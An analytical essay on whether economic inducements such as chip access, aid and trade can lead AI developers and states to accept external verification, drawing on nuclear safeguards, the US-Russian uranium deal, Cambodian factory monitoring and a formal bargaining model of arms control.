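# Whether economic inducements make AI developers accept external verification

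## What is offered, what is inspected and what counts as acceptance

External verification means checking a party's conduct through people or devices that the party does not control, such as inspectors, auditors or monitoring hardware. Nuclear inspection is the best-known example. Researchers and some officials now discuss something similar for advanced AI, because a state or company may hold back on a dangerous project only if it can tell that its rivals are holding back too. Most such verification needs the consent of the inspected party, which usually has something to lose by consenting. Economic inducements (money, aid, trade, market access, legal protection) are one way to compensate for that loss, but whether they work is disputed.

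One possible inducement is access to AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large models. A government that controls the export of these chips can offer them to a developer abroad on condition that outsiders may check how the developer uses them. The United States made such an offer in October 2024. Until then, exporters had to seek individual licences for advanced chips bound for many countries. Under the new Data Center Validated End User programme, a data centre operator could qualify once, in advance, and then receive chips under a general authorisation. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control office, said that operators would get easier access "in return for their commitment to fulfill U.S. national security requirements".

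Under the rule behind the programme, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), US agencies would consider whether the operator agreed to on-site reviews by American officials and would look at its technology roadmap. The operator had to supply a list of current and potential customers (unless a law forbade that), an explanation of its network, its security plans and an account of how much computing power each use required. It also had to report to the Bureau twice a year, and its national government had to give assurances.

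A rule in force since 19 November 2026 removed the programme that made this offer, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The new rule still ties chip exports to information. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not show how it vets its customers, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows the chips will serve Chinese or other restricted companies on a large scale, and the exporter then needs a licence. This is conditionality, a rule under which refusing access forfeits a benefit.

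### Kinds of inducement

In the chip case, the inducing party is the United States, which can offer several kinds of benefit in return for access. The inspected party is the data centre operator.

A side payment is a transfer that gets a party to accept an agreement it would reject on the terms alone. For example, a rich state that wants a ceiling on the size of AI training runs might pay cash to a poorer state that sees no benefit for itself in joining. Conditional aid is assistance that the giver starts or continues only if the recipient meets a stated condition. A development bank might finance a national data centre and release each year's instalment only after auditors have visited the site. The bank can then withhold the remaining instalments if the recipient refuses an audit, whereas a state that paid a lump sum on signature has no money left to withhold.

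Market or technology access is permission to sell into a market, or to buy a technology, that the inducing party controls. Nuclear inspection began with this kind of access. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, inspections in the 1950s were part of the agreements under which states received nuclear materials and technology through programmes such as the American Atoms for Peace. Access can also be temporary. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes a US rule that pre-approved the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42 as chip buyers for only 270 days.

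Economic interdependence is different because it often has no condition attached. It consists of trade, investment or supply ties whose loss would hurt both sides. Until November 2026, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could import advanced American chips without a licence. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports the change that ended this. Both sides gained from that trade, and buyers did not have to accept inspections to take part.

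### Four degrees of acceptance

A party can accept verification to four degrees: signing an agreement, admitting inspectors, admitting them everywhere relevant, and continuing to admit them. People who say that a state "accepted inspections" often mean only that it signed, and the nuclear record shows that signing can imply little about the other three.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects states under two main agreements. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets inspectors check the nuclear material that a state declares. An Additional Protocol gives them more information and wider access so that they can also look for undeclared material. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both in force at the end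 of 2024, 47 (a quarter) had only the basic agreement, and 4 had neither. The IAEA (2025), which also counts nuclear-armed states, listed 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement in June 2025, of which 144 also had a protocol.

Even a state that accepts the additional protocol has only promised access, which tells us little about what inspectors have established. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) shows that 134 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol at the end of 2022. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of them. It was still evaluating whether the other 60 had undeclared material. An unfinished evaluation doesn't mean that a state has refused verification, but it provides much less assurance than the state's signature seemed to offer.

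Signing is weak evidence of acceptance, partly because the burdens of verification begin when inspectors arrive, so a government can sign today and decide later whether to accept inspection. Parties with nothing to inspect also sign easily. Timor-Leste, which has no nuclear reactor, brought both documents into force on a single day in 2024. The four states that had neither document (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) have no reactors either. A list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which states would object to an inspection.

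Iraq did not reach the third degree of acceptance. It allowed inspectors into its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. NTI counts the discovery among the events that persuaded governments the agency needed stronger tools.

Iran has moved back and forth among all four. It has a safeguards agreement, and it also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally until 2021. When Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report, describes what followed. On 9 September 2025 Iran's foreign minister and the agency's head signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. On 19 November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned and visited many of the sites the strikes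 had spared. The next day Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. A second war followed in February 2026. As of that November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to any other facility. The fate of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained uncertain.

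Iran's case shows that an inspection obligation can remain legally in force while inspectors' access shrinks to one power station. Few inspected parties have had their declared sites bombed, so the case is a poor guide to how often signed agreements fail to secure access.

### What inspectors of AI would look at

Most proposals for AI verification start with chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Four objects of inspection recur across the proposals.

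- Chips and their location. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by how fast it answers servers at known places.
- Data centres. Inspectors would need to account for the known ones and satisfy themselves that nobody has hidden others.
- Training runs, the long computations that produce a model. An operator could keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would re-run a sample of that work, then check whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run.
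- Model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Here the inspector has to know that the model under test is the same one that the developer trained or uses.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine most of these methods and conclude that the majority need years of research before they can be used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are hopeful about the longer run. They describe six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need relatively little preparation, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues think the technical layers could probably be circumvented until research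 advances considerably. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be very hard to verify.

Inspection would also reveal things that have nothing to do with compliance. Baker and colleagues worry most about models, data and code. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Training methods are valuable too, and some data centres may serve armies or intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues call the resulting problem the transparency–security trade-off: a state that shows enough to prove compliance may show so much that it becomes less secure. Companies have a commercial version of the same worry. Under a US draft rule of March 2026, foreign chip buyers might have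 had to disclose their business models or allow site visits, as RANE's *U.S. White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026) noted. (The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week later.)

The disclosure cost is what the inspected party loses because verification reveals more than whether it complies. Its size depends partly on technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. This makes verification more feasible, but in the near term it would rely on people walking through buildings, which is probably the method a security service likes least. Harack and colleagues describe an ideal form of computing that would prove compliance and reveal nothing else, but they expect real systems only to approximate it.

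### The basic condition

A simple inequality puts these pieces together. Let P be the benefit that the inducing party pays only for access, and q the chance that it keeps its promise. Let D be the disclosure cost, and H the value to the inspected party of any forbidden activity that inspection would end. If the party refuses, it gains and loses nothing. If it accepts, it expects to gain qP and it loses D and H. So it accepts when

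qP ≥ D + H.

This treats D and H as certain losses because it assumes that inspectors will see the same things whether or not the benefit arrives. It also assumes that the inspected party is risk-neutral. A cautious government would want more in return for accepting the risk.

If P = 10 and q = 0.6, the promise is worth 6. The numbers are invented and the units do not matter.

| Situation | qP | D + H | Result |
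|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3, H = 2 | 6 | 5 | Accepts |
| D = 5, H = 2 | 6 | 7 | Refuses |
| D = 5, H = 2, but q rises to 0.7 | 7 | 7 | Just accepts |
| D = 3, H = 2, P = 0, and a benefit of 100 flows regardless | 0 | 5 | Refuses |

The inducing party will pay no more than V, its own gain from verification, so a bargain needs a P that is at least (D + H)/q and at most V. When D is 5, H is 2 and q is 0.6, the smallest sufficient payment is about 11.7. If V is 11, the inducing party will not pay that much. A more believable promise can make a bargain possible without a larger offer, since raising q to 0.7 lowers the required payment to 10.

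The last row shows trade without conditions. A party that receives 100 whatever it does ends up with 100 if it refuses inspection and 95 if it accepts, so the trade gives it no reason to accept. On this account, even a large trading relationship doesn't secure access until somebody makes part of it conditional on access, and that part is then included in P.

The inequality also explains why a refusal is hard to interpret. A party with D = 5 and H = 2 turns down an offer worth 6, and so does a party with D = 7 and H = 0, which has more secrets but is doing nothing forbidden. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification regime could presume a violation whenever a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. That presumption may be necessary, since otherwise every violator would refuse and cite secrecy, but it will sometimes be wrong.

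Each degree of acceptance needs its own calculation. At signature, D and H are close to zero, so almost any benefit is enough to secure it. Both grow when inspectors arrive, and again when inspectors ask to see the sensitive sites. If the inducing party has handed over the whole benefit by then, P for the remaining steps is zero.

Writers hold four views on how these quantities behave in practice. One is that access can be bought, because a large and credible enough benefit will outweigh what most parties stand to lose. A second, supported by a formal bargaining model, is that no payment can secure access to the most sensitive activities, because the security losses would exceed anything the other side would pay. Other writers expect trade ties to bring acceptance, though they differ over whether trade changes what a party wants or only gives its partner leverage. Some critics argue that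 inducements backfire, leaving the inspected party less willing to allow access than it would have been without an offer.

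## The view that access can be bought

People who think payment can secure access treat disclosure as a cost like any other. A company that lets auditors into its data centre gives up some secrecy, and they expect it to do so if it gets enough in return. In the inequality qP ≥ D + H, a larger payment P can cover a larger disclosure cost D, as long as P does not exceed V, the value of verification to the payer.

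There is reason to expect V to be large, because inspecting a dangerous weapon or AI system protects many states at once. Those states can share the payment, while the loss from disclosure, D, falls on one party. If ten states each gain 2 from an inspection, together they could pay up to 20 to a state that loses 12 by allowing it, though none of them would pay 12 alone. They would first have to agree on how to divide the payment, and each would prefer that the others pay. Instead of raising the payment, P, the paying states can also lower D, for example by letting the inspected party cover secret equipment.

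Payment also has an advantage over threats. David Baldwin pointed out in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that a promise tends to cost the most when it succeeds, while a threat tends to cost the most when it fails. If the other side refuses inspections, a state that offered money for them keeps the money, but a state that threatened sanctions has to either impose them, at some cost to itself, or back down.

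Thomas Bernauer and Dieter Ruloff collected work on the use of rewards in arms control in *The Politics of Positive Incentives in Arms Control* (1999). In *The Logic of Positive Engagement* (2011), Miroslav Nincic distinguishes two ways such rewards might work. In an exchange, the recipient trades a concession for the reward, but its goals stay the same. In what Nincic calls the catalytic case, the benefits gradually change the recipient's politics until it wants something different. TheView that access can be bought requires only that rewards work as an exchange.

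The largest exchange of this sort is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology and committed members to share it. Suppliers may export nuclear material and equipment to these states only if inspectors can check the material, so a government that wants a foreign reactor has a reason to let them in. (Critics reply that the technology can itself help a weapons programme.)

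That bargain compensated states for the inspections governments had in mind in 1968. When the IAEA asked for wider access under the Additional Protocol of 1997, member states already had their treaty right to the technology, and many still have only the basic safeguards agreement. Some of these states have little to inspect, but for the others this is what the compensation argument predicts, since they were asked for more access and offered nothing new in return.

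### The uranium purchase

The best-documented purchase of access began in February 1993, when the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Pavlov and Rybachenkov say in *Looking Back* that this was enough for 20,000 warheads. Russia would dilute the uranium from about 90 percent U-235, the isotope that weapons and reactors use, to the 4 or 5 percent that power stations need. USEC, an American company that the US government owned until 1998, would buy the diluted uranium and sell it as reactor fuel.

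The opening price was $82.10 per separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), a history by a senior State Department adviser, equates the 500 tonnes to 92 million units, which comes to about $7.5 billion at that price. This covered only the enrichment. Russia had to find a separate way to sell the natural uranium in the fuel, which made up another third of the fuel's value. USEC's programme had reached $8 billion by the last shipment in December 2013, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). The Moscow Times (2013) reported an American estimate of about $17 billion for Russia's total revenue.

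The United States needed monitoring because Russia could have sold newly enriched uranium and kept the uranium from its warheads. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the access Russia gave to four plants in closed cities, which even Russians needed permission to enter. Seversk and Mayak received weapon components, cut them into metal chips and heated the chips to make an oxide. Seversk, Novouralsk and Zelenogorsk diluted the uranium.

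American monitors could visit up to six times a year for up to five days, with 30 working days' notice. They watched the chemical processing, sealed containers to track them between plants, and copied the plants' nuclear material records. From August 1996 they also had a permanent office at Novouralsk, where two to four monitors could enter the plant daily.

The American monitors could observe more than they could measure. Portable American detectors confirmed whether uranium was weapons-grade, but Russian technicians had to operate them while the Americans watched. At Novouralsk the monitors could ask for samples from the pipes up to four times a year, and by October 1998 they had 11, which showed that the plant was diluting weapons-grade uranium. Each sample showed the uranium's condition only at the moment a technician took it. Instruments fixed to the outside of the pipes where the streams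 of uranium met worked better. Timbie explains that they exposed the gas inside to radiation and measured its response, which gave a continuous record of each stream's enrichment and flow rate. Two of the three diluting plants had these instruments by 2004.

Russia kept its four warhead dismantlement plants closed. American monitors saw containers from those plants but never saw a warhead taken apart, and the instruments on the pipes could not show whether the uranium had ever been in a warhead. In 1998 the US energy secretary proposed access to dismantlement, and Russian officials answered that this belonged in other arms control agreements. GAO mentions no payment attached to the proposal, so we can't tell from the refusal whether a larger sum would have worked.

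Monitors did gain access to an operation that involved a smaller secret, the cutting of weapon components. The components' shapes were classified, so as late as 1999 the monitors could not watch the cutting, although Russia had agreed in 1996 to let them. The Americans suggested that the plants cover the components with a shroud. By 2004, Timbie listed the cutting among the operations that monitors observed.

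In October 1996 Russia agreed to a list of stronger measures, including the detectors and the instruments on the pipes, in return for $100 million. This is about as close as any government has come to buying access at a stated price. In February 1998 the US Department of Energy counted 95 percent of the measures as in place, but that figure made the result look better than it was. The first continuous instruments were not installed until early 1999, two years late, and American officials said they could not be highly confident without them. A Russian official had described that installation as a pilot test with no definite plans for other plants, although the Americans believed they had already secured the right to install the instruments at those plants.

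The $100 million was also an advance on future deliveries, so the price of access is hard to state. If Russia would otherwise have borrowed the money for a year at 15 percent (an invented rate), receiving it early was worth about $15 million. But refusing access might have endangered the whole contract. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* attributes Russia's tolerance of intrusive monitoring largely to the more than half a billion dollars a year the deal brought in. That explanation seems right to me, though no one can observe how much monitoring Russia would have accepted for less money.

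The payments made each side dependent on the other. About a third of the fuel shipped from 1995 to 1998 left Russia before monitoring had begun at the plants, because Washington chose to get the uranium out quickly. Russia interrupted deliveries in 1998 because nobody was paying for the natural uranium. Shipments recovered after a settlement in March 1999, for which Congress had provided $325 million.

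Russia also received the right to monitor the American enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and five fuel factories, to check that the fuel did not end up in American weapons. Its officials made seven visits from 1996 to 1998. Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, expected this monitoring to continue after the last delivery, until the Russian fuel had left the American sites. The United States gave up little by agreeing to it, since it no longer needed new weapons uranium, but the monitoring let Russia present the arrangement as mutual. The Americans had made 359 monitoring visits to Russian plants by the time deliveries were 95 percent complete, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*.

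The deal also helped persuade Ukraine to commit to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium in 1,900 warheads it was sending to Russia, so the United States advanced $160 million to Russia, which supplied Ukraine with reactor fuel. Timbie calls the compensation crucial, but he says the same of the security assurances and dismantling aid that came with it.

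This is good evidence that a government will open secret plants for money. It is weaker evidence about verification in general, because H, the value of forbidden activity, was close to zero. Russia had already decided that it could spare the 500 tonnes, and the monitors were checking goods that it wanted to sell. They had no right to look for weapons uranium elsewhere, though one American estimate put Russia's stock at 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994. A comparable AI agreement would pay a developer to hand over old chips for destruction. Inspectors could count those chips far more easily than they could establish that the developer has no hidden data centre.

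Western aid also became a weaker inducement as Russia grew richer. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist, told The Moscow Times he regretted that Russia had not decided to dilute substantially more uranium. The newspaper noted that Russia had wanted Western aid when it made the deal, whereas Vladimir Putin made a point of rejecting handouts.

### Cambodia's garment factories

In Cambodia, the inspected parties did have something to lose from being caught. Until the end of 2004, the United States limited how many garments it would import from each country, so permission to sell more was valuable. A January 1999 trade agreement offered Cambodia up to 14 percent more quota each year if the government supported better working conditions, according to the *First Synthesis Report on the Working Conditions Situation in Cambodia's Garment Sector* (2001) by the International Labour Organization (ILO),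 the UN's labour agency. The test was whether factories "substantially" complied with Cambodian labour law and core labour standards. According to The Cambodia Daily, no bilateral trade agreement had contained such a clause before.

The government had signed, but the inspectors needed to enter private factories. Any factory could hope to export more under a larger national quota, even if it kept inspectors out, so each had a reason to leave inspections to its competitors. Polaski (2005), in *Combining global and local forces*, credits government intervention with stopping this free-riding. Participation was formally voluntary, but the government reserved export quota for factories that registered for monitoring. A factory that refused therefore lost its access to the American market, and that threat is a much stronger inducement than a share in a larger national quota.

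Monitoring began under a project launched in May 2000. The ILO trained local people to inspect the factories and consulted a committee of government, manufacturers and trade unions, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group. The inspectors' typical findings suggest that they did not simply approve every factory. They found no forced or child labour but often found incorrect wages. In a substantial number of factories, overtime was compulsory or exceeded the legal limit, and some factories discriminated against union members. In April 2004 the ILO reported on changes at 62 of 65 factories it had profiled earlier.

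The American reward ended with the quota system on 1 January 2005. Monitoring continued under Better Factories Cambodia, although a simple reading of the compensation argument implies that factories should then have stopped admitting monitors. Polaski (2006) explains that foreign clothing companies valued the monitoring as insurance for their reputations. The Phnom Penh Post's *Safeguarding the Cambodian dream* describes a World Bank survey in which key buyers called labour standards a top priority and rated Cambodia above Bangladesh, Thailand, Vietnam and China.

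So the payment may have continued with a different payer. However, buyers who say they care about labour standards do not always pay for them, and monitoring that a government already requires can outlast its original purpose. Changes in the publication of results offer a better test, because buyers can reward a factory only if they know how it treats its workers. The ILO stopped naming non-compliant factories in its public reports around 2006 and began again in 2014. Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown, Rajeev Dehejia and Raymond Robertson (2012) found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* that improvement slowed after the naming stopped, although factories did not return to their earlier practices. Robertson later found that compliance rose once naming resumed. Inspectors had access throughout, so access alone does not explain all of the improvement.

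The Cambodian and Russian deals involved different losses. Cambodian factories gave up real savings from underpaid overtime (H), but their loss from exposing secrets (D) was small because a payroll contains few worth stealing. In the Russian uranium deal, D was considerable and H was almost nothing. A leading AI developer might face large losses of both kinds, and neither case shows that a payment would cover them together.

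### Sharing the benefits of AI

Several recent proposals would offer a share of AI's benefits to states that join a safety agreement. The most detailed survey, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), sorts the possible benefits into resources for building AI (chips, data, training and skilled people), access to finished models, and money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

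The recipients would mostly be low- and middle-income countries, and the suppliers would be the states that host the leading developers, chiefly the United States and China as of January 2025. Some supporters want to share unconditionally, for reasons of fairness, while others want commitments in return. Dennis and colleagues describe a possible American offer modelled on the nuclear programme Atoms for Peace. Members would commit to safe development and keep high-risk models from non-members. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

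Trade could have a similar effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether states meet common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, staying out would become expensive for almost everyone else.

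A benefit works as an inducement only if the recipient would not get it anyway. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that markets may spread AI's benefits without any agreement, and note that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at the start of 2025. Ordinary access to these products is therefore a weak inducement. Suppliers would have to offer something scarcer, such as chips in short supply or models that companies do not sell to the public, and these are the things they are most reluctant to share.

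The amounts on offer so far are also modest. The United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, for training and wider access in developing countries. By comparison, Russia was receiving about $450 million a year for the enrichment in its uranium alone. Divided among many countries, $100 million might persuade a government with no large AI projects to sign an agreement, but it would hardly persuade one with a secret project to open that project to inspection.

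Recipients have their own reasons to doubt the promise. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that earlier benefit-sharing schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, poorer countries have provided genetic resources for research but have usually not received the resulting products, such as pandemic medicines. A government that remembers this will doubt the promise (a low q) and will want the benefit before it opens its data centres.

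### Whether the supplier can take the benefit back

Suppliers, by contrast, worry that a recipient will take the benefit and then deny inspectors access. How well suppliers can protect themselves depends on what they share.

| Benefit | What the supplier can do if inspectors lose access |
|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Switch it off |
| Share of profits | Stop later payments |
| Chips | Stop later deliveries, but the recipient keeps the chips it has |
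| Downloadable model | Nothing |

Downloadable models are the clearest problem. Dennis and colleagues count open-source release among the ways to share access, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that users can retrain it to get round its safeguards. An openly released model is useless as an inducement for continuing access, because the recipient has the whole benefit on the first day. It is also available to everyone, including states that refused to join.

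Access over the internet seems to solve this, but it puts the recipient at risk. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could renege, and that a country which had planned around the promised benefits might end up more dependent than before. If a hospital system is built on a foreign model, for example, the supplier could switch it off over a dispute unrelated to inspections. A cautious government will therefore value the offer less. The features that protect the supplier thus tend to lower q, while a benefit the recipient can safely count on gives the supplier no leverage over the recipient later.

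Regular exchange partly solves this problem. In the uranium deal, neither side had to trust the other with more than a small part of the total, since Russia could stop shipping and USEC could stop paying. An AI agreement could copy this by releasing chips in yearly batches as inspections go ahead. This would work less well if one batch were enough to build the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

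### Who could pay a leading developer

These proposals are mostly aimed at states that are behind in AI. They face a more basic difficulty with the leaders, who already own the chips, models and profits that would be shared. Offering the United States access to American models, for example, cannot induce it to accept inspectors. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss benefit sharing mainly as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront. They add, following Dennis and colleagues, that the leaders might welcome larger markets abroad, but that gives the leaders a reason to supply benefits and little reason to admit inspectors.

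The most valuable thing a leading state could receive is probably a rival's restraint. If the United States and China each fear what the other is building, each might open its data centres in exchange for access to the other's. The inducement would be verification itself, which neither country could buy, and the bargain would depend on whether each learned enough about its rival to make up for what it revealed. The Russian visits to American fuel plants were a mild version of such an exchange.

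A leader could also pay a state that is catching up to stop racing. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a credible share of the winnings might be worth more to such a state than a risky attempt to win. But they report that in models of AI competition, sharing technology can encourage the lagging state to race by raising its chance of winning. In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to that state, its chance of winning is 10 percent, and racing costs it 15. Its expected winnings are 10, less than the cost, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that doubles the chance to 20 percent, the expected winnings rise to 20 and racing becomes worthwhile. Offering money or finished products instead avoids some of this effect, though a government can spend money on chips.

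### Paying for signatures and paying for inspections

Many of these proposals leave unclear what recipients would have to do in return for the benefit. Scholefield and colleagues present incentives as a way to "attract signatories" and discuss verification separately, in terms of chips, reporting and inspections. The treaty they recommend provides for audits, routine inspections and challenge inspections (of sites where someone suspects a breach), but it does not tie benefits to any of them. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a short version of the report by Dennis and colleagues, discusses making access conditional on "adopting common governance frameworks", which a government could do by passing a law, without accepting external verification. The full report comes closer to linking benefits to verification when it mentions making them depend on compliance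 with safety protocols, since someone would have to check compliance.

The distinction matters because signing requires little of a state. Suppose a promised benefit is worth 12 to a state that fully trusts the promise. The state loses nothing by signing, 4 by admitting inspectors to declared sites, and another 6 by admitting them to every relevant site. The benefit exceeds the total loss of 10, but the result depends on when the state receives it.

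| Paid at signature | Paid when declared sites open | Paid when all relevant sites open | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | Signs and admits nobody |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Opens declared sites only |
| 0 | 5 | 7 | Opens everything |

The payment schedule that works gives a state nothing for signing, which is awkward for diplomats who want many countries at a ceremony. The state must also trust that the largest payment will come last. Even then, the payments only get the sites opened. To keep them open, the supplier needs something left to give, as the United States had in Cambodia while it could still grant or withhold extra quota each year.

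## The view that security sets a limit no payment can pass

Staged payments can get inspectors into every site only if the inspecting side keeps paying once they are inside. It probably will if the inspectors learn little that their government could use. What American monitors knew about the layout of a Russian dilution plant gave Washington no reason to break the uranium deal. But inspectors may learn where a rival keeps its missiles or who guards its leader, and their government may then gain more by acting on that knowledge than by honouring the agreement. A government that expects this will not let the inspectors in.

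Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem formally as bargaining between two states. Arms are expensive, so two rivals would both do better to agree on the outcome that an arms race would produce and keep the money. Such agreements are rare, they argue, because the monitoring that would dispel fear of cheating often reveals too much about the state being monitored. Where this problem is severe, no division of the gains between the two states can produce an agreement.

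### How the model works

State A wants to inspect state B, which might build arms in secret. In each period, the two states divide something worth 1, which represents everything they dispute.

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
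3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success makes B stronger, everyone learns of it at once, and A has to offer more from then on.
4. If the attempt fails, A may still find out about it. Spies and satellites detect it with probability τ_c while B is closed. Inspectors raise that to τ_o if B is open.

If B opens up to inspection, its cheating becomes easier to detect, but A's prospects in a conflict, which can mean a war or an arms race, may also improve because inspectors see more than arms. As before, disclosure harms B, but here A can also use the information B gives up.

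In an arms control deal, B doesn't arm and A gives it a larger share than it otherwise would. Proposition 3 in the paper sets two conditions for a deal in which B is open to inspectors. The transparency requirement is that B must expect to lose more by cheating in secret than it could gain:

δ[λ + τ_o(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_nB − V_pB].

S is the surplus, or how much more the two sides together get from the deal than they would if it broke down. The left side multiplies S by the chance that B loses it, because its arming succeeds and becomes obvious or because inspectors catch a failed attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, compared with its position after punishment (V_pB), minus the cost of trying. Better inspection raises τ_o, which makes the condition easier to meet.

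The security requirement is that neither side should do better by breaking the deal openly:

1 + δW_oA − k + δ[λW_nB + (1−λ)V_cB] ≤ 1/(1−δ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit of 1 next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| k | B's cost for one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| W_nB | B's value from conflict once it has new arms | 5 |
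| V_cB | B's value if the deal collapses while B is closed | 3 |
| W_oA | A's value from conflict while B is open | Varies |

The right side of the security condition is all the value the two states will ever be able to split, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left side is the minimum total needed to keep both in the deal. The 1 is the value of the current period, which they have already split before B can cheat. The term δW_oA is what A could get by attacking or racing next period, using what its inspectors have learned. The remaining terms are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm.

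With the example's values, B's terms come to −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3), or 2.86. Adding the 1 gives 3.86, so the condition becomes 3.86 + 0.9 × W_oA ≤ 10. A deal is possible only if W_oA is below about 6.8. For example, the left side is 9.71 when W_oA is 6.5, which meets the condition, but 10.61 when W_oA is 7.5, which does not.

If inspections give A no advantage in a conflict, a deal always exists, however tempted B is to cheat, and inspection never has to be perfect (Corollary 2). If they do give A an advantage, and spies and satellites alone can't deter B from cheating, a deal exists only when some level of inspection deters B and still satisfies the security condition (Corollary 3).

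Whether any level of inspection can deter cheating without passing the limit depends on how fast inspectors pick up useful secrets as they get better at catching cheats. Suppose conflict is worth 6.5 to A and 2.5 to B when B is open to inspection, which leaves a surplus of 1. Inspectors then deter B if they catch about one failed attempt in ten. Suppose also that conflict is worth 6 to A without inspection. If that value rises by 0.2 for every ten percentage points of detection, it reaches the limit of 6.8 only at about 40 percent, which leaves plenty of room for inspections that deter B. If it rises by 1 for every ten points, it reaches the limit at about 8 percent, before inspectors catch enough to deter B.

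Coe and Vaynman expect the second situation when the forbidden activity is small, quick and close to other secrets. They compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production takes a few large plants that work slowly. Bombs could be made at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit them. In an appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect, which is closer to the position of the United States and China in AI. The result is much the same, except that a severe problem on either side is enough to prevent the deal.

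### Why a larger transfer does not help

When W_oA is 7.5, the two states have 10 to divide from the next period on. A will break the deal unless its share is worth at least 7.5, and B will expel the inspectors unless its share is worth about 3.2, so together they need about 10.7. If A keeps 7.5, B has only 2.5 and expels the inspectors. If A pays B another 0.7, B will let them stay, but A is left with 6.8 and does better to attack. No payment between them can satisfy both, because it doesn't increase the total they have to divide.

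In the inequality qP ≥ D + H, the chance q that the payer keeps its promise was fixed. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that q depends on what the inspectors learn and how much their government is paying. A larger payment makes the deal worse for the payer, which is then more likely to break it. This is a more serious objection to the compensation view than the claim that secrets are expensive.

But the result holds because the total is fixed. Coe and Vaynman leave trade out of their model, so this extension is not theirs. Suppose that while the deal lasts the two states also gain a combined 0.1 a period from trade, and that this trade ends for good if either breaks the deal. The total rises from 10 to 11, but the left side rises only by the current period's 0.1, because a state that breaks the deal loses all later trade.

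| Case | Left side | Total to divide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_oA = 6.5 | 9.71 | 10 | Deal |
| W_oA = 7.5 | 10.61 | 10 | No deal |
| W_oA = 7.5, with trade that ends if the deal does | 10.71 | 11 | Deal |
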